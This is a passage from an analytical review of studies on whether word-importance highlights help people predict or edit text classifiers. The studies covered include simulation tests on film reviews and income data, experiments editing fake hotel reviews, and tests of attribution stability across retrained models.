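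Their remedy is to reverse the order. The classifier first labels the whole text, then a program selects a highlight, and the classifier must give the highlighted words alone the same label. If it does, the reader can safely take the highlight as evidence. In "The plot was slow", which the invented classifier labels negative, "slow" would pass this check and "plot" would fail, because "plot" alone gets a positive label. But the check is weak when a label is the classifier's default. In "The plot was gripping", "was" would pass, because the classifier labels any text without an opinion positive.

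Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many uninformative highlights can pass, and propose highlighting words that explain why the classifier chose one label over another. In one case, a classifier labelled a news article about faulty Siemens phones as technology instead of business. Without the headline, it would have chosen business, and adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the label to technology. The reader can see from this what those words did, much as they could from a counterfactual score.

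No experiment on readers accompanies the argument, which mainly concerns words that are either marked or unmarked. Studies with people partly support the idea that readers bring their own reasoning to a highlight. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests that people think better of a highlight when it matches the words they would have marked. Participants in a study of fake reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), treated explanations as being about both the AI's reasoning and the review. But neither these results nor ratings from 1 to 7 show whether people take a highlight for a summary or for evidence. It would help to ask them whether changing an unmarked word could alter the label, since only someone who takes the highlight for a complete summary should rule that out.

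## Predicting a film-review classifier

A requester can read every highlight as intended and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with the next review. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help with such predictions by having students predict the outputs of two classifiers, first without explanations and then with them. One classifier labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data, with columns such as age, education and marital status, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. On the film reviews, no kind of explanation clearly improved the students' predictions. How much this result means depends on how the test worked and how many people took it.

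### Four shortcuts to a good score

In earlier simulation tests, people could do well without learning how the classifier behaved. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal explain the classifier's predictions on one set of texts and test people on another, measure people's accuracy before showing them explanations, and use texts that the classifier gets wrong half the time. Other studies show the problems that can arise without these precautions.

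The most obvious shortcut is to infer the classifier's label from the explanation itself. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had crowdworkers guess a classifier's label for a film review with its 10 or 20 most important words already highlighted. In one example, a classifier mistakes a disappointed review of a Steve Martin film for a positive one, and the highlighted words include "funniest" and "hilarious". Someone could guess the label from those two words without knowing how the classifier would treat another review.

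People also learn from examples alone. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) describes tests with a model that answers questions about pictures. People predicted its answers better after practice with it, but explanations did not improve their predictions further. An experimenter who only measures accuracy after showing explained examples would mistake the effect of the examples for an effect of the explanations.

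The third shortcut is to judge the review and ignore the classifier. The film-review classifier was right about 81% of unseen sentences, so a perfect judge of reviews would predict 81% of its labels. Hase and Bansal balanced their selection so that the classifier was right about half of the sentences, which lowers that score to 50%. When participants predicted the labels of altered texts, repeating the original label also scored 50%, because the alterations changed the label half the time.

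Finally, participants had to answer every item. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) had let people answer "I don't know" and scored only the remaining answers. On the same income data, people who had seen one rule-based explanation answered only 43% of the items but got all of those right. People who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. If both groups had tossed a coin for the items they skipped, they would have scored about 72% and 66%, a much smaller difference. Ribeiro and colleagues had a reason to let people abstain, since someone who knows the limits of what they have learned is better off than someone who is confidently wrong. But such a test favours explanations that cover very few cases.

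### Five kinds of explanation

Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words or columns with their weights, a starting value and the total. Anchor gave a rule, for example that a review containing both "not" and "bad" will almost always get a positive label. The decision-boundary method searched 10,000 variations of the input for the one that got the opposite label with the fewest changes, then showed the steps leading to it. This method is the study's closest equivalent to a counterfactual score.

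The prototype method is itself a classifier that compares a text with 40 stored examples for each label and chooses the label of the most similar one. Its explanation consisted of that example and up to six importance scores. The composite combined the other four methods.

### What a participant did

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's labels. They then predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. The difference in accuracy between the two rounds measured how much the explanations helped.

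In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its true label and the classifier's label, next to an altered version of the input. For film reviews, a program usually made the altered version by replacing up to five words with others that occur in similar contexts. Participants predicted the classifier's label for the altered version, then later predicted it again while viewing an explanation of the original.

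One item was a sentence about teenage boys that opens with "a cynical and serious look". It was a positive review, but the classifier had labelled it negative. LIME's explanation started from 0.54 and added these weights:

$$0.54+\underbrace{0.15}_{\text{look}}+\underbrace{0.10}_{\text{best}}-\underbrace{0.08}_{\text{teenagers}}-\underbrace{0.12}_{\text{they}}-\underbrace{0.18}_{\text{cynical}}=0.41$$

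The total is below one half, which fits the negative label. The altered version replaced "cynical and serious" with "crass and deliberate". Without "cynical" the total would be 0.59, so a participant might predict a positive label. But the explanation gives no weight for "crass", which could count against the review just as much and keep the label negative.

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took the tests a second time with different data and a different kind of explanation. Hase and Bansal discarded data from two participants who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. This left 39 tests with 2,166 responses, 1,103 from the forward test and 1,063 from the counterfactual test.

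### What the explanations changed

The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed after they saw explanations. The ± figures give 95% intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The first two results columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
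|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

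Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of the labels correctly on film reviews and 71% on the income data. On film reviews, the composite produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. LIME's interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The study therefore gives no evidence that importance scores help people predict a text classifier, but it doesn't rule out a gain that a requester would find useful.

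The intervals are wide because 39 tests had to cover ten combinations of data and explanation, so most combinations had only three or four people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points, the experiment would have needed about twelve times as much data for each kind of explanation. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results with caution, but other researchers have relied on them fairly heavily. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which proposes software agents as stand-ins for human participants, uses the accuracies from this study as the human results that the agents should match.

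Only two of the twenty results are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on the income data (p = .014) and the prototype method in the counterfactual test (p = .032). If no explanation had any effect, twenty comparisons would still produce one such result on average, and if the comparisons were independent, they would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. These comparisons are not independent, because every response counts once under its type of data and once under its type of test. Hase and Bansal don't report correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for twenty would require a p-value below .0025, and both results are above that.

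Participants in the prototype group were predicting the output of the prototype classifier, not the one that LIME and Anchor explained. Their gain suggests that a classifier with built-in explanations can be easier to follow, but that doesn't help someone who already has a classifier and wants it explained.

LIME's gain on the income data may be partly due to practice. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round entirely to the explanations. But by then, participants in the forward test had studied the 16 examples twice and attempted every test item once, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Scores on the income data rose by an average of 3 points with the other four kinds of explanation. Practice could account for some or all of that rise, and for a similar amount of LIME's 11-point gain.

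### Ratings and correct answers

LIME also received the highest ratings on both datasets, even though its measured gain on the film reviews was only 1 point. On the seven-point scale, participants gave it an average of 4.78 for the reviews and 5.36 for the income data.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether participants in the counterfactual test were more often right on items whose explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is not evidence of a connection, but it doesn't rule one out. An increase of 5 points for each step on the scale would add up to a large difference in accuracy between the lowest- and highest-rated explanations. Hase and Bansal acknowledge this. Their practical advice still holds, because anyone who wants to use ratings instead of testing understanding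 needs evidence that the two are related.

### When the score itself is no help

Some wrong predictions were hardly the participants' fault. The classifier gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the label changed to negative. LIME had started from 0.91 and given each of its five words, including the three that were replaced, a weight smaller than 0.04, so a participant who trusted the weights would have expected a positive label. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after the explanations, and no method improved accuracy over the first round.

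The weights may have been accurate for the original sentence, and "devoid" may have changed the label by itself. Participants did better when the replacement resembled the original word. In "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", "sucks" became "bothers", while "funny" and "moment", which had the high positive weights, stayed. The label did not change, and 5 of 6 responses from the LIME and prototype groups were right, up from 3 of 6.

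### Columns and words

LIME's gain was 10 points larger on the income data than on the film reviews. The interval on that difference is about ±13 points, so it could be due to chance. But there are good reasons to expect a real difference, and some later evidence for one.

LIME explanations score the same columns repeatedly in the income data, but mostly different words in the film reviews. Sixteen explanations with five scores each contain 80 scores. Spread over the income data's 12 columns, that is six or seven scores per column on average, so a participant can begin to notice, for example, that being married counts towards a high income. In 16 film reviews, the 80 scores may belong to nearly 80 different words. Most of these won't appear in the test reviews, so participants will have seen no score for most of the words there.

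A word's score also depends on the words around it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that counts "not" as positive in a sentence where it precedes "bad" and as negative in one where it precedes "good". Both scores may be right, but a reader who has seen only one will apply it in the wrong place. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage, because LIME doesn't indicate which other texts a score applies to.

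*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) offers better evidence that people can apply scores from one row of a table to another. In the study, 335 online participants predicted the outputs of classifiers for three tabular datasets, including the income data, each cut down to five columns. One group saw no explanations. The others saw a bar for each column that showed its importance and, for some participants, also which label it favoured. After ten practice rows, people who had practised with bars generally predicted better than the group without explanations, even on rows where no bars were shown. Hase and Bansal had no such comparison group. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people with bars made two guesses for each practice row and the others made one.

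Bin Rawshan and colleagues learned from interviews with 20 students how people did this. Those who saw which label each column favoured made a rough sum of the bars on each side. When the bars were gone, they tried to remember how a similar value had counted before. This is feasible with five columns, but a sentence from a film review can easily have twenty words, and the task seems to get harder quickly as the number grows. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people tried to predict a simple linear model's estimates of apartment prices. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, participants could do this when the model used two features but not when it used eight.

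If the problem is that single words lack context, explanations that point to whole sentences might help more. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same before-and-after design, but with a language model as the participant. The model saw how three other models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, then predicted how they would answer a second one. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points when it was told which sentence had mattered most for the first answer, but changed by only −1.1 to +0.6 points when it was told which word had. The result is only suggestive, because the participant wasn't a person and the models it predicted were answering questions, not classifying reviews. But it fits the idea that readers learn little from a word out of context that they can apply to other texts.

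### Sixty reviews and random highlights

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) gave people more examples to learn from. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 60 film reviews. For 40 of them, they saw highlights meant to explain the classifier's label, and for the other 20 they had to predict the label without highlights. Because the classifier was normally right 93.5% of the time, the researchers again selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

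One group of workers saw highlights chosen by LIME, another saw highlights based on attention weights, and a third saw random words highlighted. The LIME group predicted 68% of the labels correctly, the attention group 69% and the random group 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Comparing against random highlights tests whether the choice of words matters, just as the empty explanations in the chess experiment tested whether content mattered. It can't show whether highlights are better than none, because every group saw highlights. Based on a rough estimate from the published p-values, LIME's true effect compared with random highlights could be anywhere from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 8, and attention's from a loss of 14 to a gain of 2. A substantial benefit in this setting therefore looks unlikely for attention highlights but remains possible for LIME.

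The two real methods, LIME and attention, mostly picked different words. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top tenth of tokens chosen by each method for the same kind of classifier and found an overlap of only 15%, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. People who had learned from largely different highlights were almost equally accurate, as one would expect if they had made little use of the highlights.

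### Whether the test is too hard

Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people can't learn to simulate a classifier from a few fixed examples, whatever explanations they are given. Arora and colleagues agree, and argue that simulation is difficult "especially after viewing only a few examples". If they are right, people who fail a simulation test probably fail because the test is too hard rather than because the scores are unhelpful.

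Several of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering in the prediction rounds what they had learned from the examples, which gives some support to the idea that forgetting weakened the results. Bin Rawshan and colleagues object that nobody has checked whether the cause was forgetting or poor explanations. The counterfactual test relies much less on memory, because the explanation is on the screen when the participant answers. LIME's gain in that test was 5 points, with an interval of ±11 and both types of data counted together. That is about the same as in the forward test, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the weak results.

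More examples don't obviously solve the problem either. In their main experiments, Pruthi and colleagues replaced people with student models, which learned from the classifier's labels and the highlighted words. After learning from 1,000 reviews, one student matched the classifier on 91.5% of new ones when trained without highlights, 93.9% with attention highlights and 91.3% with LIME highlights. A weaker student that learned from 4,000 reviews improved from 71.1% to 77.1% with LIME, but random highlights also raised it to 75.8%. People read very differently from these models and might learn more from highlights. Still, highlights on 1,000 reviews improved the first student by only about two points at best, so highlights on sixteen are unlikely to help much.

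Some kinds of explanation do improve predictions in this sort of test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* follows Hase and Bansal's two-round design, using explanations that a language model wrote of its own answers. The explanations improved human participants' predictions. They also improved the predictions of two language models acting as participants, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. The task was easier because the explanations stayed in view and the questions were yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, but the result shows that the design can detect a large benefit.

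Someone who uses a service like Amazon's to ask why one review received a negative label gets the scores for that review. They may look at a dozen more, but they are unlikely to study hundreds. If sixteen explained examples are too few to learn from, as the objection holds, most of these people will not learn to predict the classifier either, and the scores would have to be useful to them in some other way.

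Arora and colleagues responded by changing the task. They alternated two practice reviews with one test review to give participants less to remember, and asked them to edit each review until the classifier's confidence in its label fell. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) keeps the prediction task but controls how accurate the explanations are, so it can test whether people fail because the explanations are wrong.

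## Editing hotel reviews to change a classifier's label

Arora and colleagues wanted a classifier whose labels participants couldn't guess from their own reading of the text. They used one that detects fake hotel reviews, because few readers can spot these, whereas most can tell whether a film review is positive.

### A task that people do badly

The reviews come from a collection that Ott, Choi and colleagues introduced in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They took 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid 400 crowdworkers a dollar each to invent one, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for it. A later extension added negative reviews, for a total of 1,600. Three students judged 160 of the original reviews and correctly labeled 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of them. Only the first did significantly better than chance.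 Arora and colleagues put human accuracy at about 60%, close to the best student's score. Their BERT classifier labeled 89.8% of reviews correctly, and their linear classifier 87.8%.

The linear classifier has one weight per word, like the invented film-review classifier. In a similar classifier, Ott and colleagues found that "Chicago", "my", "husband" and "vacation" counted towards a fake review, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" counted towards a genuine one. They suggest that people who have stayed in a hotel can describe its layout, while people making up a visit write more about things outside the hotel, such as who they travelled with and why. Few participants would come up with such a list unaided, so they could learn something from an explanation.

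Judging the reviews and ignoring the classifier also earns very little here. Someone who is right about 60% of reviews will agree with BERT when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, that happens in

$$0.60\times0.898+0.40\times0.102\approx0.58$$

or 58% of cases, not far above the 50% of a coin toss.

### Guess, edit, repeat

The study divided 175 crowdworkers into seven groups of 25, then excluded two people from one group for breaking the rules, which left 173 participants. Two groups worked with the linear classifier and five with BERT. Each person had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, which took about 90 minutes.

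For each training review, participants first guessed the classifier's label. They then saw the actual label, the classifier's confidence in it and, except in the control groups, highlights on the words. They had three minutes to edit the text to lower the confidence and, if possible, change the label. The software updated the label, the confidence and the highlights a few seconds after each edit. People made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw how the classifier responded to about 225 texts, compared with the 16 that Hase and Bansal's students had studied.

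Participants edited a test review after every two training reviews. On the test reviews, they could still see the classifier's confidence change as they edited, but they no longer saw any explanation. Since everyone had the same live feedback, comparing the groups measures what people had learned from the explanations.

Participants' edits could not change the guest's experience described in the review. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not add a complaint about rude staff. Arora and colleagues rejected submissions that deleted half of the original words or rewrote nearly everything, and read the rest to check that they followed the rules. Without these checks, participants could have replaced a fake review with a genuine one. Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each changed label.

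One BERT group saw no explanations, one saw LIME highlights and one saw integrated gradients. The other two saw explanations from a linear student model. The researchers downloaded 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, labeled them with BERT, and fitted the linear model to those labels. Like MOXIE's student, this model imitates another classifier, but it gives each word the same weight in every text. One of the two groups saw highlights based on these weights, and the other saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label.

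### What remained without the explanations

The table gives the results for BERT. "Confidence removed" is the average fall in BERT's confidence in its original label, in percentage points. The last column combines guesses on training and test reviews, because participants always guessed before they saw an explanation of the review.

| Explanation in training | Labels changed, training | Labels changed, test | Confidence removed, training | Confidence removed, test | Labels guessed correctly |
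|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 57.1% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 56.6% |
| Student's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 60.5% |
| Student's weights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 55.7% |

Integrated gradients helped people only while the highlights were visible. In training, participants who saw the highlights changed significantly more labels than the control group, but in the test, the difference almost vanished. Participants seem to have used the highlights to choose which words to edit in the current review without learning much that helped with the next one. The 95% interval for the difference in the test runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of 9, so a small lasting benefit is possible.

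The group with the word list did much better than the control group, even after the list was removed. It changed the labels of about 79 of 250 test reviews, compared with 31 of 250 for the control group. Arora and colleagues estimate the gain at 18.7 percentage points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. They don't report a correction for their many comparisons. This gain would remain statistically significant after one, but the benefit of integrated gradients in training would not.

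The gain from the student's weights without the list is borderline, with intervals of −0.8 to +15.4 percentage points for labels changed and −0.7 to +10.7 for confidence removed. Arora and colleagues write that these weights help people lower BERT's confidence in both phases, but in their table the test-phase result is significant only at the 10% level.

The paper contradicts itself more plainly in its results for the linear classifier. The classifier's weights describe it completely and accurately. With those weights shown as highlights in training, participants changed 36.7% of labels, compared with 8.2% in the control group. In the test, without the highlights, they changed 16.0%, compared with 15.0%, and lowered the classifier's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9. The paper's text describes this last difference as significant at the 5% level, but its table gives an interval from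 −0.2 to +6.0 and marks the difference as significant only at the 10% level. The intervals for the two groups' separate averages barely overlap, so a cruder comparison would give the result in the text. The table's figure accounts for participants having different test reviews and is probably safer. Either way, these accurate scores had a large effect while participants could see them and a small effect afterwards.

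Arora and colleagues recommend confidence removed as a finer measure than correct guesses. For BERT, it isn't much finer than a count of changed labels. In every row of the table, and in both phases, the average confidence removed is between 0.70 and 0.79 points for each percentage point of labels changed. We would expect this if BERT's confidence in its label stays very high until an edit switches it to the other label. The measure is more informative for the linear classifier, whose confidence changes a little with every word.

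People in the LIME group tended to edit the words it scored highly, so its poor result is not due to people ignoring it. In that group, 67% of first substitutions fell on the top fifth of words by score, compared with about 20% if participants had chosen words at random. This was the highest figure for any explanation. Some of this may be because people prefer to edit the kinds of words that LIME picks out, and the paper gives no corresponding figure for the control group. But edits to these words contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student's weights.

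### What a word list can teach

The two groups that learned from the student model differ only in whether they had the list, so comparing them shows its effect. The list raised the share of labels changed in the test from 21.3% to 31.6%. The paper reports no test of this difference, but its other intervals suggest a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, which would make the gain real but its size uncertain.

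One likely reason is that the list suggests replacements, while highlights cover only words already in the review. Participants did draw on the list in the test, where 18% of their insertions and 24% of their deletions included words from it. Both shares were slightly higher than in training, when participants could still look at the list.

A list is also much shorter than the highlights it summarises. Reviews in the original collection average about 116 words, so 20 training reviews contain over 2,000 words, each with its own shade. From the highlights alone, participants would have had to notice which words repeatedly appeared in the same colour. The list gave them just 40 words, which they saw again with every training review. They never had to remember it for longer than one test review, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered the words the next day.

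The student model's highlights seem to have taught participants more than LIME's, although both looked the same on the screen. Another possible reason is that a word's weight in the student model never changes, unlike its LIME score. What a participant learns from one review therefore applies to the others, at least as far as the student model matches BERT. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* analyzed participants' reasoning and found something similar for explanations in sentences, which could help when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the next question.

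Fixed weights make the student less accurate, because BERT takes context into account. The student gave the same label as BERT to 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this is weak evidence because most reviews on TripAdvisor are presumably genuine, and the paper doesn't report how many BERT labelled as such. If it was 85%, a student that always answered "genuine" would have scored almost as well. The participants' edits are better evidence. They removed and inserted the student's words, and BERT's confidence fell by more than twice as much as in the control group, so the list must be largely true of BERT, at least for hotel reviews like these.

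Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, had used the same reviews to test whether people could learn from a classifier how to spot fakes. Their participants had to judge the reviews themselves, not predict the classifier's label. Some studied ten reviews with highlights, others read six general rules (for example, that fake reviews contain more superlatives), and others did both. All the trained groups were right about 60% of the time. Only the rules and a random selection of examples were significantly better than no training, and no kind of training was significantly better than another. But a rule like "more superlatives" is harder to apply than a single word to look for, like "Chicago", and all four people interviewed after studying only the rules said there were too many to remember.

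In the interviews, seven of the twelve people who had studied highlighted examples said they simply memorised words. One explained a decision with "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". These people were making their own word lists from the highlights, which suggests that providing a list would save them the trouble. When Lai and colleagues let people see highlights while judging, those from a linear classifier helped more than those from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate, so a simple model may be easier to learn from even when its predictions are worse.

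Neither experiment shows that a list could replace highlights. Arora and colleagues had no group with only the list, and none with a list of 40 random words, which might have encouraged people to try bolder edits. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners worked with an image classifier, and those who had explanations of single images as well as global ones did significantly better than those with only global ones. Highlights may show people how to apply a general rule to a particular case. For the linear classifier, the most important untested combination is highlights based on its true weights together with a list of its strongest words. Participants saw only the highlights, and it's quite possible that a list would have produced the lasting gain that the highlights did not.

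### Manipulation and understanding

One objection is that changing a label shows skill at manipulating a classifier rather than an understanding of it. A writer of fake reviews, for example, might find it useful to avoid the word "Chicago" without caring why this works.

An earlier experiment shows that people can manipulate a classifier without understanding it much. Wright and colleagues (2021), in *RECAST*, built a tool for editing comments that a classifier considers toxic. It shows a live toxicity score, underlines the words that received the most attention and suggests replacements. Fifty crowdworkers edited four comments in a plain text editor and then four with the tool. The classifier labelled 9.9% of the comments toxic after editing without the tool and 2.4% after editing with it, but other people who rated the edited comments generally found those written with the tool more toxic.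 Participants could get a comment past the classifier by accepting suggested words and watching the score fall, without knowing how the classifier works. Wright and colleagues didn't test what people could do afterwards without the tool.

Arora and colleagues tested everyone without highlights, suggestions or a list, which answers part of the objection. Trial and error can't explain the differences between groups either, because the control group had the same live feedback and the same three minutes. The group that had earlier been given the list changed two and a half times as many labels because of something its members remembered about BERT.

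It is unclear whether remembering a few effective words amounts to understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is so, from enabledness, knowing how to do something. Both can be shallow or deep. For a program that prints a song about 99 bottles, shallow enabledness means being able to make the song start at 77, while deep enabledness means being able to restructure the program so that it no longer prints "1 bottles". Taking "Chicago" out of a review is closer to shallow enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to depend on each other, and a participant who removes "Chicago" on purpose knows one fact about the classifier.

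The guessing results seem to support the objection more strongly. The group with the word list was the best at changing labels but guessed only 55.7% of them correctly, the lowest of the five groups. None of the explanations significantly improved guessing for either classifier. If these people understood BERT, one would expect them to predict its labels better.

How the researchers counted may partly explain the result. The figure combines all 30 guesses, including those participants made after seeing few or no explanations. If the list had raised accuracy by 10 points, but only over the last ten guesses, the average would have risen by only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. Arora and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing the groups on the late guesses alone.

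Predicting a label also requires more knowledge than lowering the classifier's confidence in it. Someone who knows that "Chicago" counts towards a "fake" label can lower that confidence by removing the word, but can't predict the label from that alone. On this view, the participants' knowledge was real but too fragmentary for prediction. This also fits the finding that even true weights did not improve guesses about the linear classifier.

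Psychologists have argued about a similar gap for decades. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people control simulated systems, such as a sugar factory. Practice made them better at controlling the system, but no better at answering questions about it. Many researchers took such results as evidence that people can learn a skill without gaining knowledge they can put into words. *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (1995) offers a simpler explanation. People who control the system well keep it near its target, so they see fewer of its states and have less to report. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) reviews the evidence and finds little support for a strong separation between skill and knowledge people can put into words. The 1995 explanation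 could apply to hotel reviews too. Editing stopped as soon as the label changed, so the most successful participants may have seen the fewest variations of each review.

The objection also applies to predicting a classifier's decisions, and if neither editing nor predicting counts as evidence of understanding, it is hard to say what would. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can reproduce a process step by step without understanding it, so correct predictions don't prove understanding either. In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), explanations helped people predict an image classifier's decisions but did not improve their knowledge of which features mattered to it.

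Some researchers avoid the problem by defining understanding as a set of abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition under which a person understands something if they have at least one of the relevant abilities, which range from recognising it to designing it. By that standard, the group with the word list understood BERT to some extent, so the objection fails by definition. But this definition is too permissive, because the requester still needs to know which ability they have gained. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) more usefully suggests that knowing how outputs vary with inputs may be enough for most users. That is what someone needs if their honest review keeps being rejected, but someone deciding whether the classifier should reject reviews at all needs more.

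That person would want to know why "Chicago" counts against a review, as did all twelve of the interviewees who learned from Lai and colleagues' examples. The reason is that people who invent a stay tend to name the city, but a linear classifier contains only a weight for the word. A participant who understood the reason might replace "Chicago" with a detail about the lobby and find that the detail has no effect, because the classifier has no weight for it. The people who memorised words therefore had a more accurate picture of this classifier. Knowing the reason does help people predict where the classifier will go wrong. For example, it would count "Chicago" against a review of a New York hotel even if the word were part of a specific and honest comparison.

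Editing can lead people to that kind of insight. One of Wright and colleagues' participants wrote two sentences to test the toxicity classifier. It gave 100% to an affectionate sentence with a swear word and 2% to a politely worded wish that someone would not wake up the next day. The participant correctly concluded that there was "clearly a flaw in the system". The task only required lowering the score, but this person used the live score to test a hypothesis about the classifier. In *Editable XAI* (2026), people edit the rules in the explanation instead of the input and watch the predictions change. Participants said this helped them understand the AI's decisions.

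A few more questions at the end of the hotel experiment would show whether participants had only memorised the list of words or had learned something broader. Participants could read ten new reviews, each with two proposed edits, and say which edit would lower BERT's confidence more, without any live feedback. Half of the edits would use words from the list, and half would use words that participants had never seen highlighted. People who had only memorised the list should do well on the edits with listed words but no better than the control group on the rest.

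## How accurate a score must be before it helps

One set of highlights in the hotel experiment was certainly accurate, because it showed the linear classifier's own weights. No one can be sure that highlights for a neural network are accurate. Accuracy varied widely between methods in the tests with planted tokens, but highlights from an inaccurate method would look just as neat to a requester. Researchers mostly respond by trying to make scores more accurate, assuming that this will help readers. A 2026 experiment tested this assumption by showing people highlights of known accuracy.

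### Same labels, different words

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested whether importance scores stay the same when they should and change when they should. They paired each of four pretrained language models with each of four collections of texts (financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies). For each of the 16 pairs, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the language model. The two classifiers gave the same label to 88% to 98% of texts.

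The researchers then took texts on which both classifiers agreed and compared the top quarter of tokens for each, $A$ and $B$, using this measure of overlap:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Both classifiers labeled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. A simple gradient method's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense" and two fragments of "deftly" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists, 2 of the 10 distinct tokens. On another sentence, the two lists matched completely.

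For a second comparison, the researchers replaced the weights in a trained classifier's top layers with random numbers. The table shows the average overlap in both comparisons. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input, each with random noise added.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and scrambled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
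| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The first column understates how much the lists agree. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 56% share about 72% of their tokens, and random lists would overlap by only about 14%. Lists can also differ without either being wrong. When "enormously" and "entertaining" are each enough for a positive label, one classifier may rely more on the first and another on the second, although Zafar and colleagues expect classifiers that give the same labels to have the same important words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features overlap in this way. A faithful ranking must put the two words in a different order for each classifier, a stable one must keep the same order, and a complete one must include both words. A requester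 may therefore get a different explanation of the same label after the owner retrains the classifier, even if both explanations are accurate.

The second column is more troubling, because the gradient methods hardly distinguished a trained classifier from a scrambled one. But the scrambled classifiers still had a working language model underneath. On the film sentences, the scrambled BERT classifier was right only 21% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With its two labels swapped, it would have been right 79% of the time, so it still responded to sentiment. The gradient scores in this test had no sign, so they could correctly have ranked the same words highly for both classifiers. SHAP scores normally have a sign, which may partly explain why only SHAP distinguished the classifiers. This explanation is less convincing for the biographies, which have 28 possible labels. The scrambled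 classifiers labelled about 1% to 3% of them correctly, yet the simple gradient's lists still overlapped by 71%.

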